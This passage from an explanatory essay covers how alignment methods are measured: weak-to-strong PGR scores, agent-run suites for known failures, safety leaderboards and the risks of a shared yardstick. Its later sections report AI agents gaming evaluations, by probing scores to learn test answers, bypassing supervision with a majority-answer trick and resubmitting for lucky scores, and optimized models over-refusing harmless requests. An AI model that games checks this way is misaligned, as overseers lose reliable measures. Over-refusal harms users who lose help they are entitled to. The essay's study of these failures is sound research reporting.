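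A deeper limitation is that computing the ceiling requires correct labels, which people supervising a superhuman system would not have. PGR can therefore compare methods on problems that people can already solve, but it can't show how well a method works when nobody knows the answers. A small model's mistakes may also differ from a person's, so a student model that learns to ignore the small model's mistakes might still copy a person's.

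### Suites for known failures

For failures that people already recognize, researchers can collect several benchmarks and try to improve scores on all of them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this job to AI agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). The study covered ten failures, including deception, flattery, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) and reward hacking.

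Before admitting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. The labels had to be correct, and the responses had to show the failure itself, not a misunderstanding of the test. The benchmark also had to differ from the others for the same failure and finish within about 30 minutes. The researchers then matched each failure with a small open-weight model. To leave room for improvement, the model's starting score on every benchmark had to be between 0.05 and 0.9. Each benchmark also needed at least 25 separately scored cases.

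The first rules make sense for any benchmark suite. The limits on starting scores work better for an experiment than for a permanent standard, because they exclude a benchmark once models do well on it, and each new model may need a different set of benchmarks.

Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to train the model, each using about half an hour on one processor. Their score for a benchmark was

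closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

This is PGR with the untrained model as the starting point and a perfect score as the ceiling. The overall score was the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. As with BLEU, a zero on any part makes the overall score zero, so the agents could not neglect any benchmark.

For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and reduced almost every failure in conversations with Petri. Petri had done poorly with its standard scenarios in AuditBench, but here it had separate instructions for finding each failure.

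These unseen tests were designed to be new examples of the same failure. Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different problems, for example, and did not expect a fix for one to fix the other. The results are therefore good evidence that the methods did more than memorize a benchmark, but weak evidence about failures other than those ten.

The methods also made the models worse at following precise instructions, which the study's pass-fail check mostly missed. Scores on a test of this skill fell for all ten failures, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The check would reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

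For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But each person had only one attempt, with up to eight hours to prepare it, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, it raised that model's alignment score on Petri to 65%, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was optimizing the Petri score directly, so this comparison probably makes its work look better than it was.

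### Who could make a measure stick?

A good test is of little use as a common yardstick if developers can ignore it. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues noted in *HELM Safety* (2024) that developers reported fairly standard results for capability but a narrow and idiosyncratic choice of safety benchmarks. Nothing ensured that the major models were tested on the same benchmarks. They cited a finding that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but only 12 had been used to evaluate the leading models. To address this, they ran five benchmarks on 24 models themselves.

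By late 2026, several outside groups were doing this. Gray Swan had published reports on 78 models, and the research organization FAR.AI had announced a ranking in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get their help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard that includes only defenses some developers already use, so it is hard for other developers to call the standard impractical.

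The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which published *Toward a safer future* (2026), launched a Safety Index on December 1. The index combines four public tests with one of the company's own, and measures how well a model refuses harmful requests while answering harmless ones. Its name is broader than what it measures, though the company presents the index as a first step.

MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers, has the arrangement most like SPEC's, in which rival companies agreed on a shared test. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes its benchmark for the risks of AI products, which it developed through an open process. MLCommons publishes an overall grade and a grade for each hazard. The benchmark covers English and French, with Chinese and Hindi in development. A version that tests resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get around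 a model's safeguards) was still a draft. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* also mentions a group working on a standard for agents, where most of the problems in the table at the start of this section arise.

Governments have more power to insist on a measure, but their benchmarks are recent and mostly narrow. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) presents the first benchmark from an agreement that Scale AI signed with a center at the US agency NIST in February 2025. The benchmark came out 20 months later and covers only chemistry that could serve either research or harm. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark in July to address concerns such as data leaks and false statements.

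Britain's AI Security Institute has worked on testing methods as well as tests. It published a study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues in which about ten questions, chosen to suit each model, were enough to estimate the model's score on several benchmarks. This cuts the cost by 97% to 99%, so an institute could afford many more tests. The researchers recommend that leading laboratories adopt the approach.

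Standards bodies have so far had more success standardizing how organizations manage AI than how models behave. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages its AI systems but doesn't define a score for a model. Laboratories can also test each other's models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models and published the results. A rival has the skill and motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them. Because each company used its own tests, the exercise did not produce a common score.

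Most of these efforts measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, for which right answers are easiest to write down. None yet gives AuditBench or PGR the role that DARPA gave word error rate. A funder could do that fairly cheaply by funding research on auditing tools only if every group tests its tool on the same secret collection of flawed models. It would not need the laboratories' permission, because researchers can build such models from open-weight ones.

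### What a shared score could cost

One drawback of a common yardstick is that chance and arbitrary choices can decide which methods look best. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked about 55 language models on every possible set of four tasks from the eight in SuperGLUE, a standard test of language understanding. Across the 70 sets, six different models came first, and almost 60 of the sets gave different rankings of the top three. Many of the models were variants of one design, so some of the leaders probably had similar scores. But researchers often have to choose between close competitors, and a method that ranks poorly by chance may never get the follow-up work that would have improved it. A standard for alignment could narrow research in the same way.

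Goodhart's law may also take effect much faster when AI agents do the optimizing. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving a team of agents only one prompt injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). Three more teams each optimized for a single jailbreak benchmark, and on average their winning methods made almost no difference on benchmarks the teams had not seen.

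A single benchmark also rewarded refusing everything. On HarmBench, methods that the study rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the acceptable ones. The most extreme model helped with only 6% of harmless requests.

Agents may also exploit the scoring. In the PGR experiment, an agent could work out the right answer to a test question by changing only its answer to that question and checking whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was around ten in hundreds of hours of work. On mathematics problems, one agent ignored the teacher and told the student to choose the most common answer, which was usually correct. Fresh problems would not expose this trick, because it works on them too. Somebody had to read the method to see that it had nothing to do with supervision. Wen and colleagues had not predicted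 any of the tricks they found.

Chen and colleagues used stricter defenses, including an AI monitor that read the agents' code, and still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. None became a reported result, but the researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The greatest danger of a common yardstick is false assurance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records that several leading models earned grades of "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate in normal use, but that every model tested became less safe under jailbreak attempts. The grades were accurate for normal use, but a buyer who saw only the grade could easily assume it covered jailbreak attempts too.

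A clean audit can mislead in the same way. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and an auditor that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the auditor detects 86.6% of flaws, as the best tool did on AuditBench's easier models, the chance of a flaw falls to

(0.1 × 0.134) / (0.1 × 0.134 + 0.9) = 1.5%

If it detects only 22.2%, the average for the hardest group, the chance falls to 8%. The two audits would produce the same report, and readers could not tell how reassuring it was without knowing which group the model resembles. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark that plants flaws in only one way could create false confidence in tools that fail on harder cases.

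### One measure or several?

The experiments with AI agents strongly support using several measures. Methods that had to improve three to five benchmarks at once also worked on unseen benchmarks, while methods that had to improve only one mostly did not. Several measures together can also reveal a problem that each would miss alone. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, give an example from AI companies' use of AI in their own research. More use of AI in high-stakes decisions or a few more defects in the AI's work might each be harmless, but a rise in both would be a serious concern. Lotfi and colleagues want several kinds of evaluation so that researchers don't abandon ideas that the current tests undervalue.

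Adding measures has limits, however. Chen and colleagues used Petri to check methods from different parts of the agents' ranking for two failures. Methods from the middle of the ranking achieved most of the improvement, and the top ones did little or no better. The sample was small, but the result suggests that after a certain point, higher scores on a suite may not mean safer behavior.

The case against several measures is that developers can pick the ones that flatter them. Suppose four companies have equally safe models, and five unrelated tests each rank them at random. A given company has a 25% chance of coming first on any one test, but its chance of coming first on at least one of the five is

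1 − (3/4)⁵ = 76%

Most of the companies could therefore truthfully advertise an undeserved first place. Dehghani and colleagues describe a similar practice, which they call "rigging the lottery", in recommender systems and reinforcement learning, where researchers had no agreed set of benchmarks and could choose tests that suited their methods.

Combining the tests into one number would stop developers from choosing among them, but somebody would have to choose the weights. Stanford HAI reports that training to improve one quality, such as safety, privacy or fairness, consistently made others worse, so the weights would affect which qualities developers sacrifice. The geometric mean would discourage some of these sacrifices, because a very low score on one test sharply lowers the total, but it still weights every test equally.

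A better remedy is to have an outside body, rather than developers, choose the tests in advance, run all of them on every model, and publish every result side by side. Some of the evidence would have to stay confidential, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect sensitive figures privately and perhaps release only industry totals. The outside body would also need to keep at least one test secret and replace it regularly, because developers can now use AI agents to optimize any score they can compute.
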